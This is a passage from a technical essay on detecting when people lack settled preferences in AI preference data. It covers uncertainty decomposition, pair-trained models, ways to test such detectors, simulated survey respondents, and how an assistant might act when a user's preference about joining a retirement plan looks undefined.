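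People may also answer "no view" when they do have a preference. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan et al., 2020) compared two groups who were given the same 15 choices between hypothetical kidney patients. One group of 62 could answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of its 930 answers. The other group of 60 had to pick a patient, and picked the more popular one 83% of the time. The first group would have matched that figure without the coin if about 71% of its coin flips had become votes for the more popular patient. This estimate is rough because the groups contained different people, but it suggests that many coin flips came from people who leaned one way.

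One of their examples shows why someone with a leaning might still want to flip a coin. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker. When people could flip a coin instead, most did. They may have thought that one drink a week shouldn't decide who gets a kidney, which is a settled view about fairness, but a detector trained on their coin flips would learn to label it an undefined preference.

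The labels fail in different ways, so training a separate output for each is safer than merging them into one. If a detector predicts that someone will tick "no view" but also that their answers will stay the same, the developer can see the conflict.

### Splitting a model's uncertainty

Another approach is to start from a model that predicts answers and work out why it is unsure. The usual measure of how unsure it is, *entropy*, is in bits:

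H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of answer A. Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, about 0.47 when p is 90% or 10%, and 0 when the answer is certain.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, describe a model that predicts a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast, based on an X-ray. The scan may be ambiguous, or it may be clear to a doctor but of a kind that the model can't read. They use a standard formula to separate the two:

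H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + ( H(p̄) − E[H(p)] )

- p is the true chance of answer A. The model doesn't know it, so it assigns a probability to each possible value.
- p̄ is the average of those values, which is the model's prediction.
- H(p̄) is the total uncertainty in the prediction, or *predictive entropy*.
- E[H(p)] is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the model learned the true value of p. More data would not remove this *aleatoric* part.
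- The difference between them is the *epistemic* part, which more data would remove.

Suppose a model predicts 50% because it assigns equal probability to a true chance of 90% and a true chance of 10%. More data could remove about 0.53 of its 1 bit of uncertainty, leaving 0.47. If the model instead assigns all its probability to a true chance of 50%, more data could not remove any of the uncertainty.

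It is tempting to treat the part that data can't remove as a measure of undefined preferences. But most reward models predict the answer of a rater drawn at random, and for them this part has two sources. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates them in an appendix about numerical ratings:

variance of a new rating = variance within raters + variance between raters + epistemic variance

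The same sum works for choices if A counts as 1 and B as 0. A known 50/50 split has a variance of 0.25. This variance is all between raters if the public consists of two firm camps, and all within raters if everyone tosses a coin. Separating the two kinds of variance takes repeated labels from the same rater, as in the framework of Chew and colleagues. Lail can decide where to buy more labels without separating them, but a detector of undefined preferences has to separate them.

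The solution is to predict the answers of a particular person, such as Ruth. Data can then remove the uncertainty caused by disagreement between people, because the developer can ask Ruth which camp she belongs to. The remaining uncertainty comes from Ruth's own inconsistency, whether she lacks a view, is indifferent or sometimes makes mistakes.

A preference can be undefined even when the model's uncertainty is low. If Daniel's answers depend on the order of the replies, a model whose inputs include that order can learn to predict them perfectly, with no uncertainty of either kind. The developer should therefore get a prediction for each order and check whether the favored reply changes.

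### Training on pairs of answers

A model trained on single answers has little reason to split its uncertainty correctly, since a 50% prediction fits the data equally well whatever the cause. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, solve this by training on pairs. They compare the model to a student in an exam, who gains from peeking at someone else's answer only if he doesn't already know the material. The method has four steps:

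1. Collect two independent answers to each question.
2. Have the model predict the first answer.
3. Show it the first answer and have it predict the second.
4. Adjust the model to give higher probability to both answers.

Suppose the model gives Ruth a 50% chance of choosing A. She chooses A, and the model raises its prediction for her second answer to 95%. Its uncertainty about that answer has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.29, so it learned about 0.71 bits from the first. Her preference was unknown. If the prediction had stayed at 50%, the first answer would have been no help, and her preference would be undefined or she would be indifferent. (The 0.71 bits is a little less than the whole epistemic part, because one answer doesn't reveal her exact chance of choosing A.)

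Johnson and colleagues prove that this works if the model is *calibrated* on pairs, meaning that pairs to which it gives a 30% chance occur 30% of the time. The variance of the true chances around its prediction is then:

V = P(A) × ( P(A again, after seeing A) − P(A) )

For Ruth, V is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, close to the maximum of 0.25. When the prediction doesn't move, V is 0.

They also prove that the true chance lies within √(V/β) of the prediction in at least a share 1 − β of cases. Suppose a developer flags people whose predictions stay near 50%, and wants to guarantee that 95% of them have a true chance between 25% and 75%. Then V can be at most 0.05 × 0.25², or about 0.003, so the prediction can move by no more than about 0.6 percentage points. This is a worst-case bound, so a looser cutoff may work in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover a prediction that moves from 50% to 55%.

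One experiment used photographs that had each been labeled by more than 50 people, with the middle of each picture scrambled to make the task harder. The best pair-trained model estimated its average squared error at 0.153, close to the true figure of 0.150. The experiment also tested an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as a measure of ignorance. The ensemble's true error was almost the same, 0.148, but its estimate was only 0.014 because its networks had failed in similar ways and so agreed with one another.

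The two labels in each pair came from different people, which suits a model of what the public sees in a photograph. A model of one person's preferences needs both answers from that person. The table shows how a well-trained model that starts at 50% should respond to an answer of A.

| The public | Next prediction of A after a stranger chose A | Next prediction of A after the same person chose A |
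|---|---|---|
| Everyone firmly prefers the same reply, but the model doesn't know which | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50% | Near 100% |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

Pairs from two people measure what the model doesn't know about the public. Only pairs from one person separate firm camps from coin-tossers.

A person with no settled view can still give the same answer twice, because they remember their first answer or because the options came in the same order both times. The model will learn from those matches too. Reversing the order for the second answer helps, because the predicted chance of a match should then rise for Ruth, fall toward zero for Daniel and stay at 50% for Mei.

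Reversed pairs are not enough by themselves. If people like Ruth and people like Daniel are equally common and the model can't distinguish them, the rises and falls cancel and its prediction stays at 50%, as it would if everyone answered at random. Adding pairs that keep the same order fixes this, because both groups repeat their answers on those pairs, while people who answer at random repeat theirs only by chance.

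A second prediction of 80% is as ambiguous as 80% retest agreement. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method from two answers to any number, k. Two answers are enough to separate the two kinds when uncertainty is measured by variance, but describing how the chance of giving a particular answer varies from person to person takes more. The error in that description shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

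### Reward models with more than a single score

Earlier researchers tried to build indecision into the reward model itself. McElfresh and colleagues gave each of three responses a score (A, B and "flip a coin") and made higher scores more likely to win:

P(response r) = e^(S_r) / ( e^(S_A) + e^(S_B) + e^(S_coin) )

In the simplest version, S_A is the utility of A minus the utility of B, S_B is the reverse, and S_coin is a fixed threshold λ. People are most likely to choose the coin when the two utilities are close, so this version models ties. In other versions, people flip a coin when neither option is good enough, when both are very attractive, or when neither is better in every respect.

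They fitted these models to 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The tie model predicted 29 of them best, the model of two attractive options 22, and a neural network 30. They used twenty answers per person for fitting and twenty for testing, so chance may have determined which model did best for some people. Still, people probably choose the coin for different reasons. All the versions also assume that a person could rank every pair if they had to. They can describe someone who declines to choose, but not someone like Nora, who has no ranking of law and music.

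Keswani and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, later measured instability directly by repeating questions. They also built a regression, close to a simple detector, that predicts how often a person will stick to their usual answer on a given pair of patients. Answers were less stable when people took longer, when they relied on more features, and when their other answers implied that they saw the two patients as nearly equal. Predicted stability fell by about four percentage points for each unit the patients' estimated scores moved closer together.

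The last measure may partly reflect how noisy a person's answers are in general. Its scores come from a model fitted to each person's other choices, and if someone answers at random, the fitted model gives every feature a weight near zero, so all patients look nearly equal. This would help predict which people are inconsistent, but not which questions they answer inconsistently.

*Distributional preference learning* gives each response a range of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a version in which each response has an average score μ and a spread σ:

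P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A wide spread means the score depends on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects raters' answers but isn't among the model's inputs.

The test used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness judgments, 77% when it learned only from harmlessness judgments, and 53% when it learned from both. The lower figure for the combined judgments shows that the method detected that information was missing.

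A wide spread doesn't show what is missing, however. Hidden context includes who the rater is, what instructions they followed and any passing noise in their judgment, so the spread could come from groups with firm, opposing preferences or from people like Daniel. The model also can't learn the spread from a single evenly split pair, because the formula gives 50% whenever the averages are equal. It has to infer the spread from how each response does against others.

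*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a rater has an intended preference that outside factors sometimes reverse, and estimates the chance of a reversal for each comparison. This should help when people misread or misclick. For Daniel, though, this method would infer a preference that he doesn't have and treat half of his answers as corrupted.

Xing, whose model allows for limited attention, recommends recording response times. Xing reanalyzes an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.

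Response time is therefore a useful input for a detector, but 0.035 bits per answer is very little information. The experiment also doesn't show that response times can reveal a large difference that people have overlooked, because its large differences were easy to see. Someone who misses a flaw in a chatbot's reply might answer just as fast as someone who finds one.

### Results from 2026

Lail studied a language model judge that predicts how a pool of human experts would label an item. A small regression estimates how much to trust each prediction, expressed as a number of human labels. For example, if the judge predicts a 50/50 split and its trust is 4, the prediction counts as two labels for A and two for B. Real labels are then added to these counts.

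A developer could apply the same arithmetic to one person. Suppose a model predicts that Ruth and Daniel each have a 50% chance of picking reply A. With a trust of 4, each prediction counts as two labels for A and two for B. Ruth and Daniel then answer four times each. Ruth picks A every time, so her total is six for A and two for B, and her estimate rises to 75%. Daniel picks each reply twice, so his estimate stays at 50% but now rests on eight labels instead of four. Its entropy is unchanged, but it is now more certain that his true chance of picking A is near 50%.

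Lail checked the method against known answers by describing 500 three-sided dice to the judge, with up to ten rolls of each as labels. A die's true bias determines how much its rolls vary, and that variation stands in for disagreement between experts. A correlation of 1 means an estimate ranked the dice perfectly.

| Estimate | Correlation with true disagreement | Correlation with the model's error |
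|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric part | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Epistemic part | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate tracked only the quantity it was meant to track. The judge's stated confidence did not, averaging 91 on a scale of 0 to 100 when the description contained no information about the bias and 15 when it contained almost all of it.

Lail also used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people, and obtained more labels for a tenth of them. Choosing the pairs with the most epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing those with the most total uncertainty and 14.3 for choosing those with the fewest labels. The judge was about equally familiar with all the pairs, so most of the benefit came from favoring pairs with few labels.

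Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, studied Reddit comments that three to five raters had labeled with emotions. They trained a model on the full spread of labels and kept 30 versions of its final layer. They used the differences between versions to separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, from aleatoric uncertainty. For each emotion, they compared the average aleatoric uncertainty with how often raters disagreed. The correlation was 0.489, versus at most 0.290 for other methods trained on the same labels. It fell to 0.336 on a second set of comments, and with only 23 emotions, neither figure is precise.

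Using the epistemic part to choose what to learn next worked worse than choosing at random. A standard method, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), selects the items for which this part is largest. In three runs, models trained on its selections reached accuracies of 30%, 8% and 20%, while random selection gave about 45%. Inoshita and Ueno attribute the low accuracy to BALD's concentration on rare emotions.

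Lail's successful ranking used the same score. The results may differ because Lail's extra labels updated only their own items, whereas Inoshita and Ueno retrained their model on whatever BALD selected, so a lopsided selection affected every prediction. A developer who uses the epistemic part to decide whom to ask again should therefore include some randomly chosen people and questions.

The model in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) has five small predictors, whose disagreement measures the model's ignorance, and a separate output trained directly on raters' disagreement. With the smallest language model they used, the correlation between this output and raters' uncertainty was 0.742 on restaurant reviews, 0.412 on hateful posts and 0.183 on the Reddit emotions.

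The restaurant result probably makes the task look easier than it is. The model predicted how often raters marked an aspect of the restaurant, such as noise, as "unknown", which they did for 52% of labels. If a review never mentions noise, every rater can confidently say so, and a model can learn this from the text. The 0.183 result is probably closer to what we should expect from a detector of undefined preferences. The design is still sensible to copy, with one output for a person's answer and another for whether that answer will hold.

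### How training goes wrong

A detector can score well just by learning how often preferences are undefined on each topic. If 40% of people have an undefined preference about care homes and 5% have one about spelling, a detector that reports those two rates for everyone will look informative, but it will give Ruth and Daniel the same 40% for care homes. To discourage this, the developer can train on comparisons between people who answered the same question, so that knowing the topic doesn't help, and include each person's answers to other questions as inputs.

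The study design described earlier, with 200 people and 20 repeated questions, gives 4,000 combinations of person and question, but a model trained on them could memorize which of the 20 questions people find difficult. Having 20 people answer each of 200 questions would give the same number of combinations with a much wider variety of questions. The original design is better for estimating how common undefined preferences are on a particular question.

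A model can also wrongly learn to label preferences as undefined when the question is just hard. Suppose two replies contain computer code and one has a bug that most raters miss. The raters' answers will look random, but almost all of them would choose the working code if someone pointed out the bug. In Xing's model, this is a large difference that gets little attention. The developer can add such questions to the training data, ask the raters again after explaining the difference, and label the preference as undefined only if their answers still waver. Without these examples, a detector would tend to label people's preferences on technical subjects as undefined, even though they may care a lot about the result.

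Rewards for abstaining cause a different problem. Suppose a model earns 1 point for predicting a person's choice correctly, loses 3 for a wrong prediction, and gets 0 for answering "undefined". If it is right with probability p, predicting earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. The model will therefore learn to answer "undefined" whenever it is less than 75% sure, even when a new user has a firm preference and the model only lacks the data to predict it.

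It is better to train the model to predict whether a person's answers held when someone asked again, and to penalize probabilities that are too high or too low. Even then, the mistake can return once the detector is in use. If the system stops asking people about preferences it has marked as undefined, it will never collect the answers that could show it was wrong, so the developer should keep asking a random sample of them.

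## Testing a detector without knowing the true answer

A spam filter is easy to test, because people can read each message and say whether it is spam. Nobody can check in the same way whether Daniel lacks a settled preference between the two care-home replies. A developer can still test a detector by arranging situations in which it is clear from the start whether people have a preference. On ordinary questions, the developer can have the detector predict how people will respond if asked again, and then ask them again.

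### Cases with a known answer

The simplest way to give people a preference is to pay them. Suppose people choose between a blue token worth 50 cents and a green one worth 20. Almost everyone will choose the blue token, whether they are asked today or next week and whichever token is shown first. A detector given the choices but not the values should report a settled preference. If both tokens are worth 50 cents, people should be indifferent, and adding a cent to either one should make people choose it.

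Payment can also create a preference that people find hard to act on. If the value of each token depends on a sum that many people get wrong, they will choose inconsistently, even though they all want the token that is worth more. Halevy and colleagues' participants were in this position when they bet on which of two shapes was larger. If a detector flags these participants as having no preference, that is a false positive, because they wanted to win the bet and only found the question hard.

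Long-standing tastes are more natural examples. Someone who has been a vegetarian for twenty years has a settled preference between a lentil curry and a steak. Such cases are easy, though, because the developer picked people for their consistency. A habit can also have causes other than taste. For example, someone who drinks coffee every morning may work in an office with no tea.

To test a detector on undefined preferences, the developer can ask people about invented policies, as pollsters did with the Public Affairs Act. The detector should flag the preference as undefined for everyone who takes a side, including people who take the same side every time. Since people guess what a law does from its name, the developer could ask half of them about a "Household Fairness Act" and the other half about a "Household Reporting Act". If the name changes the answers but the detector classifies both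 sets of opinions as settled, it is only measuring consistency.

Someone who chooses between two identical replies is probably indifferent, since correcting a typo in one would be enough to make them prefer it. A developer who uses such choices as examples of undefined preferences will reward a detector for mistaking indifference for an undefined preference.

A detector could also pass these tests by recognizing that the questions are artificial. To prevent this, the developer can put the same question to people who have a view and people who don't. For example, the developer could ask how a particular community garden should assign vacant plots, putting the question to gardeners who have argued about it for years and to people who have never heard of the garden.

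Even so, most known cases are extreme. Daniel has read both replies and cares about good advice, so he is quite unlike someone answering a question about a law that doesn't exist. A detector must handle the known cases before it is ready to use, but it also has to work on ordinary questions.

### Predicting what people will do next

For ordinary questions, the developer should record the detector's predictions before collecting new answers, and use people and questions that were not in the training data. The three most useful follow-ups are to ask again after a few weeks, change the wording or order, and make a small improvement to one option.

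| Person | Same question weeks later | Order swapped | One reply slightly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (settled) | Picks A again | Picks A again | Picks A, even if B is the improved one |
| Mei (indifferent) | Picks either | Picks either | Picks the improved reply |
| Daniel (undefined) | Picks the first reply again | Switches to the other reply | Picks whichever comes first |

A developer who only repeated the question would conclude that Daniel has a settled preference and might conclude that Mei does not.

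The detector's estimates also need translating before anyone can compare them with behavior. Suppose it gives each person in a group a 70% chance of having an undefined preference. If people without a view toss coins, and everyone else has a firm view but slips 5% of the time, then two answers should differ for about 38% of the group:

0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.095 ≈ 0.38

The 0.095 is the chance that exactly one of two answers is a slip. So if people behave as assumed, a change rate of 38% would support the detector's estimate of 70%.

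A good detector will look bad if a preference counts as undefined only when the person's answer changes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people choose between two options by tossing a coin, and the other 800 never change their answer. A perfect detector flags all 200. But if each person is asked twice, about 100 of the 200 will give the same answer both times by chance, so half of the flags will look like mistakes. If each person is asked four times, about 175 of the 200 will change their answer at least once.

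The *Brier score*, a common measure for probability forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result. Here the forecast is the chance that someone's answer will change, and the result is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, but a detector can score low without telling people apart. If 10% of answers change, a detector that forecasts 10% for everyone scores 0.09. The developer should therefore compare the detector with simple alternatives, such as forecasting the average rate of change for each question, or flagging people when an ordinary preference model predicts close to 50%.

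### How often a flag is right

Many systems will need a yes-or-no flag rather than a probability. How useful a flag is depends heavily on how common undefined preferences are. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 cases, each one person's preference on one question, and 200 of those preferences are undefined. The detector catches 70% of the undefined preferences (its *recall*) and wrongly flags 10% of the others (its *false-positive rate*). Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are right.

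| | 200 of 1,000 undefined | 50 of 1,000 undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined and flagged | 140 | 35 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Total flags | 220 | 130 |
| Precision | 64% | 27% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But when only 50 preferences are undefined, a developer who ignores every flagged answer removes 35 undefined preferences and also discards 95 that people do have.

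A stricter cutoff would help. If the detector caught only 40% of undefined preferences but wrongly flagged just 2% of the others, about half of its flags (20 out of 39) would be right even in the second column. A popular summary measure called *AUC* can hide a high share of wrong flags because it doesn't depend on how common undefined preferences are. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen undefined preference higher than a randomly chosen other one.

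Before using the detector on a new set of questions, the developer can estimate how many undefined preferences to expect from the share of cases it flags:

share undefined = (share flagged − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10)

If the detector flags 13% of cases, for example, about 5% of all cases are undefined. This estimate holds only if the detector's recall and false-positive rate are the same on the new questions. They may well be worse if the developer measured them on test cases about vegetarians and invented laws.

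Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty about precision. If the developer measured the 10% false-positive rate on only 100 people, the true rate could easily be from 4% to 16%. If 50 of 1,000 preferences are undefined, precision could then be as high as 48% or as low as 19%.

### People's own consistency as a benchmark

Researchers who build models of particular people face a similar problem, because they need to know how much accuracy they can reasonably expect. Their usual benchmark is how well people repeat their own answers. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. Such a model is called a *digital twin*. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *Database Report* that the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves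 did two weeks later. For example, a model would get this score by matching 68% of answers from people who repeated 80% of their own.

Toubia and colleagues then built a public dataset, Twin-2K-500, that allows the same comparison. In it, 2,058 Americans each spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions. They answered 88 of these questions again two to four weeks after the first time. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* that digital twins built from this dataset had an accuracy of 72%, which is 88% of the human retest figure.

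These percentages are easy to misread, because they give partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers / range of the scale)

A twin that answers 4 on a five-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.75. In a later set of studies by Peng and colleagues, random answers scored 0.629 on this measure. People from the same panel had scored 0.817 against their own earlier answers, so random guessing would reach about 77% of the human figure. (The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different questions.)

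A model can predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them, so retest agreement is not a ceiling on a model's accuracy. Take the earlier case in which 80% of people give the same answer twice. If everyone has a firm view and reports the wrong one 11.3% of the time, a model that knows all of those views is right 89% of the time. It does better than the retest because its predictions are compared with one error-prone answer per person, while a retest compares two. If instead 60% of people have firm views and 40% toss coins, the best possible model gets all of the first group right and half of the second, which is 80% overall.

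The same reasoning applies to one person. Let m be the chance that she gives her more common answer. A perfect predictor is right with probability m, and two of her answers match with probability m² + (1 − m)². The difference is:

m − [ m² + (1 − m)² ] = (2m − 1)(1 − m)

A perfect predictor's accuracy is never lower than retest agreement, and the two are equal only when m, the chance that a person gives their more usual answer, is 50% or 100%. The predictor therefore beats retest agreement whenever some people lean one way without always answering that way. If retest agreement is 80%, the predictor can be at most 89% accurate, which happens when everyone leans equally strongly.

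So model accuracy clearly above retest agreement is evidence that many of the people who change their answers have settled views and sometimes answer by mistake. Accuracy below retest agreement shows very little, since the model may just be poor. The evidence is also weaker when accuracy is only slightly above retest agreement. An accuracy of 82% based on 500 answers has a standard error of almost two percentage points, and some of the people whose answers are more predictable than a coin toss may lean only 60% toward one option, below the working definition's example threshold of 75%.

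A model that sees the order of the replies can also predict Daniel's answers better than a retest does. If the order is random each time, his two answers will match only half the time, but the model can predict both. The developer should therefore hide the order from the model in this test.

Twin-2K-500 has the opposite problem. In its experiments on framing and on the influence of arbitrary starting numbers, Toubia and colleagues showed people the same version both times. That is the right design for measuring how repeatable an answer is, but someone whose first estimate depended on a high starting number saw the same number again, so the answer may look more settled than it was. To test a detector, a researcher would need to give some people the other version the second time.

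### How well language models imitate individuals

If digital twins reproduced people's inconsistencies as well as their opinions, a developer could test a detector on the twins instead of recruiting hundreds of people. The twins would not get tired or remember their earlier answers.

Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing people from the Twin-2K-500 panel with their digital twins, which a language model simulated using each person's answers to 500 earlier questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, not significantly better than when the model was given only 14 facts about each person, such as age, income and party. The detailed information did help the twins' answers reflect differences between people, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers still averaged only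 0.197. The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The best twins used a *temperature* of 0, a setting that makes a language model give its most likely answer almost every time. A twin of Daniel with this setting would answer consistently whether or not Daniel did.

That study used GPT-4.1, which newer models have long overtaken, but research from 2026 has found similar problems. A Pew Research Center study in September compared AI-generated surveys with real ones. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the AI-generated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal. A question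 that leaves many people unsure could therefore appear to have a clear answer.

In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, simulated samples recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of high-profile political questions, but failed on almost everything else. (Verasight surveys real people, so it has an interest in the result.) These failures are discouraging for testing a detector, because people are most likely to lack a settled view on questions that get little attention.

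Part of the difficulty is that models rely too much on the description of the person. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models the profiles of 14,000 people in 28 European countries and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the people's own answers. The profile explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, but it produced variation in the models' answers equal to 62% and 47% of the human total. The models' answers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with the matched person's answers, while the best statistical prediction from the same profile reached 0.44.

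Suchecki and Florès also ran the same profiles repeatedly. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the profiles could not explain. It is hard to say how far this falls short, because the unexplained variation includes both lasting differences between people with the same profile and changes within one person. Repeating the question to a model should reproduce only the changes within one person.

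Bang, Kim and Min (2026) studied consistency more directly in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They found that simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. The most extreme results came from GPT-6.1-Sol, tested in October 2026, so newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. Raising the temperature or asking for more diverse answers lowered the correlations, but only by making each simulated person less consistent. On one model, consistency between two answers fell to 33–59% of real people's level over ten days.

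Bang and colleagues gave each simulated person a level of political interest, a set of values and some opinions that differ from the party line, then made the answers more consistent. On one survey, this brought consistency to 95% of the human level. But simulated people with little interest in politics got unusual, stable opinions instead of none, which follows Achen's account of voters rather than Converse's. Bang and colleagues defend this by noting that, in their data, people with weaker party loyalty were no less consistent. Whether or not they are right, a detector would find very few undefined preferences in this simulated public, because its designers left them out.

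Other comparisons look at whole sets of answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and a 68-question survey about work. Real people used more of the answer scale. One person's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points across the questions, compared with 0.79 for a simulated person. The best model scored 0.81 on an overall measure of resemblance to human data, about the same as a statistical method with no language model (0.82). The same people's real answers scored 0.89.

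*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured how far real people were from the most similar simulated person across 100 questions. A score of 1 means that the simulated people are as close as another sample of real people would be, and higher scores are worse. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys. Drawing each answer separately from the real totals gave lower scores, 1.16 and 1.25, even though the resulting "people" had no coherent set of views. That method had the advantage of using the real totals, and the models did slightly better than it once the researchers adjusted the models' totals to match the real ones.

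### Predicting "don't know"

Some of these comparisons leave out the answers that matter most to a detector. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) excluded people from each question they hadn't answered substantively. This shrank the human sample by about 10% on average, and by 13.7% on one question, while the simulated sample stayed at full size. Kumagae and Kaneko likewise skipped any question for which either the real or the simulated person had no valid answer. Both choices make sense for comparing opinions, but they mean that a model isn't penalized for attributing an opinion to someone who had none.

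A better test would keep these answers and ask the model to predict them. Pew Research Center's *PI 2026.06.17 Americans and AI Questionnaire* (2026) shows what suitable data could look like. One question is about the impact AI will have on society over the next 20 years, and the options include both "equally positive and negative" and "not sure". Skipped questions and refusals have a separate code. A researcher could check whether a model can tell people who see both sides from people who are unsure. But "not sure" may only mean that someone finds the future hard to predict, so a question about what AI companies *should* do would be a better test of whether people have a preference.

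### Model uncertainty and disagreement between people

Another common test checks whether a model is most uncertain where people disagree. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) ran this test on eight image models. Up to ten people had named the expression in each picture of a face, and 51 people had said what was in each picture of an animal or vehicle. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On 33.5% of the faces and 50.4% of the other pictures, people disagreed but all eight models gave the same answer.

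The 50.4% probably exaggerates the problem, because a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement. If each of 51 people clicks the wrong button 1% of the time, about 40% of pictures will have at least one dissenter. The correlations are better evidence because they reflect how evenly people split. The models were also trained on a single label per picture, so their training did little to reward learning where people differ.

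Even a perfect correlation between a model's uncertainty and disagreement among raters wouldn't show that the model can detect undefined preferences. Raters can disagree because they have firm but opposing preferences, and raters like Daniel, whose answers depend on the order of the options, all agree if they see A first. To test for undefined preferences, a developer has to compare the model's uncertainty with changes in each person's own answers.

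### Whether simulated people can replace real ones

Simulated people can't yet provide the final test of a detector, partly because the developer controls how often they change their answers. Bang and colleagues could make the same simulated people erratic or highly consistent by adjusting a setting, without learning anything about the people they represented. Some of the inconsistencies also come from the language model. Toubia and colleagues cite research showing that the order and labels of the options can influence a model's answers too much. A simulated Ruth might therefore change her answer when the order changes, although the real Ruth would not.

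Progress is possible, and a researcher could measure it with the Twin-2K-500 data. For each of the 88 repeated questions, the researcher would test whether the twin's uncertainty is a better predictor of which people changed their answers than the question's average rate of change. The polling company Gallup has been using interviews to build simulated versions of about 1,000 of its panel members. It plans to consider wider uses only if the evidence supports them, and a test like this would be a useful addition to its checks.

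Simulations can check a detector's arithmetic. A developer can write a short program, with no language model, that simulates 200 people: 80 choose at random, 20 always choose the first reply, and the other 100 have firm preferences but occasionally slip. The developer knows the true numbers and can check whether the detector recovers them from four answers per person. If it can't, there is no point in paying 200 real people to answer the same questions.

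## Acting when a preference looks undefined

Priya has started a new job and asks her AI assistant to fill in the paperwork. One form has a box for joining the retirement plan. If she joins, 3% of her $40,000 salary ($1,200 a year) goes into the plan and her employer adds $600, which she loses if she leaves within two years. Her last two employers had similar plans. One had ticked the box in advance and the other had left it empty, and she changed neither. The assistant's detector gives an 85% chance that her preference about joining is undefined.

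The assistant could ask her again, explain the plan, help her think it over, put off the decision, choose a default, or hand the form back unfinished. Even handing it back isn't neutral, because the employer will treat a blank form as either a yes or a no.

### Asking again

Asking a clear question takes a few seconds, and it may be enough if Priya has a view and just never read the earlier forms. But asking can also create a preference that seems to have been there already. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that any way of eliciting a preference also helps to form it. They cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain, as it is for the people a detector is meant to find.

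Suppose the assistant asks, "Shall I sign you up for the retirement plan?" and Priya says yes. The assistant saves a note that she wants to save for retirement. In March she asks for help with her budget, the assistant mentions the note, and she agrees that saving matters to her. By summer she would give the same answer whenever she was asked again. But if the assistant had first asked whether she wanted to keep her full pay for now, by summer she might be just as sure that she preferred to keep it.

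This isn't always bad, since people have to form their views on pensions somehow. But a developer should find out how often the first question determines a user's view. One way is to vary its wording at random across users and ask everyone the same neutral question a year later. If the answers still depend on the first wording, the first question created some of the preferences it appeared to measure.

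### Explaining and deliberating

Explaining the plan should help if Priya wavers because she doesn't know about the employer's $600. But explanations persuade people even when nobody intends them to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI. When the AI wasn't told to persuade and only supplied facts and counterarguments, belief in the theories fell by 11.6 points on average, about as much as when it was trying to persuade. An AI that had to persuade without evidence was clearly less persuasive.

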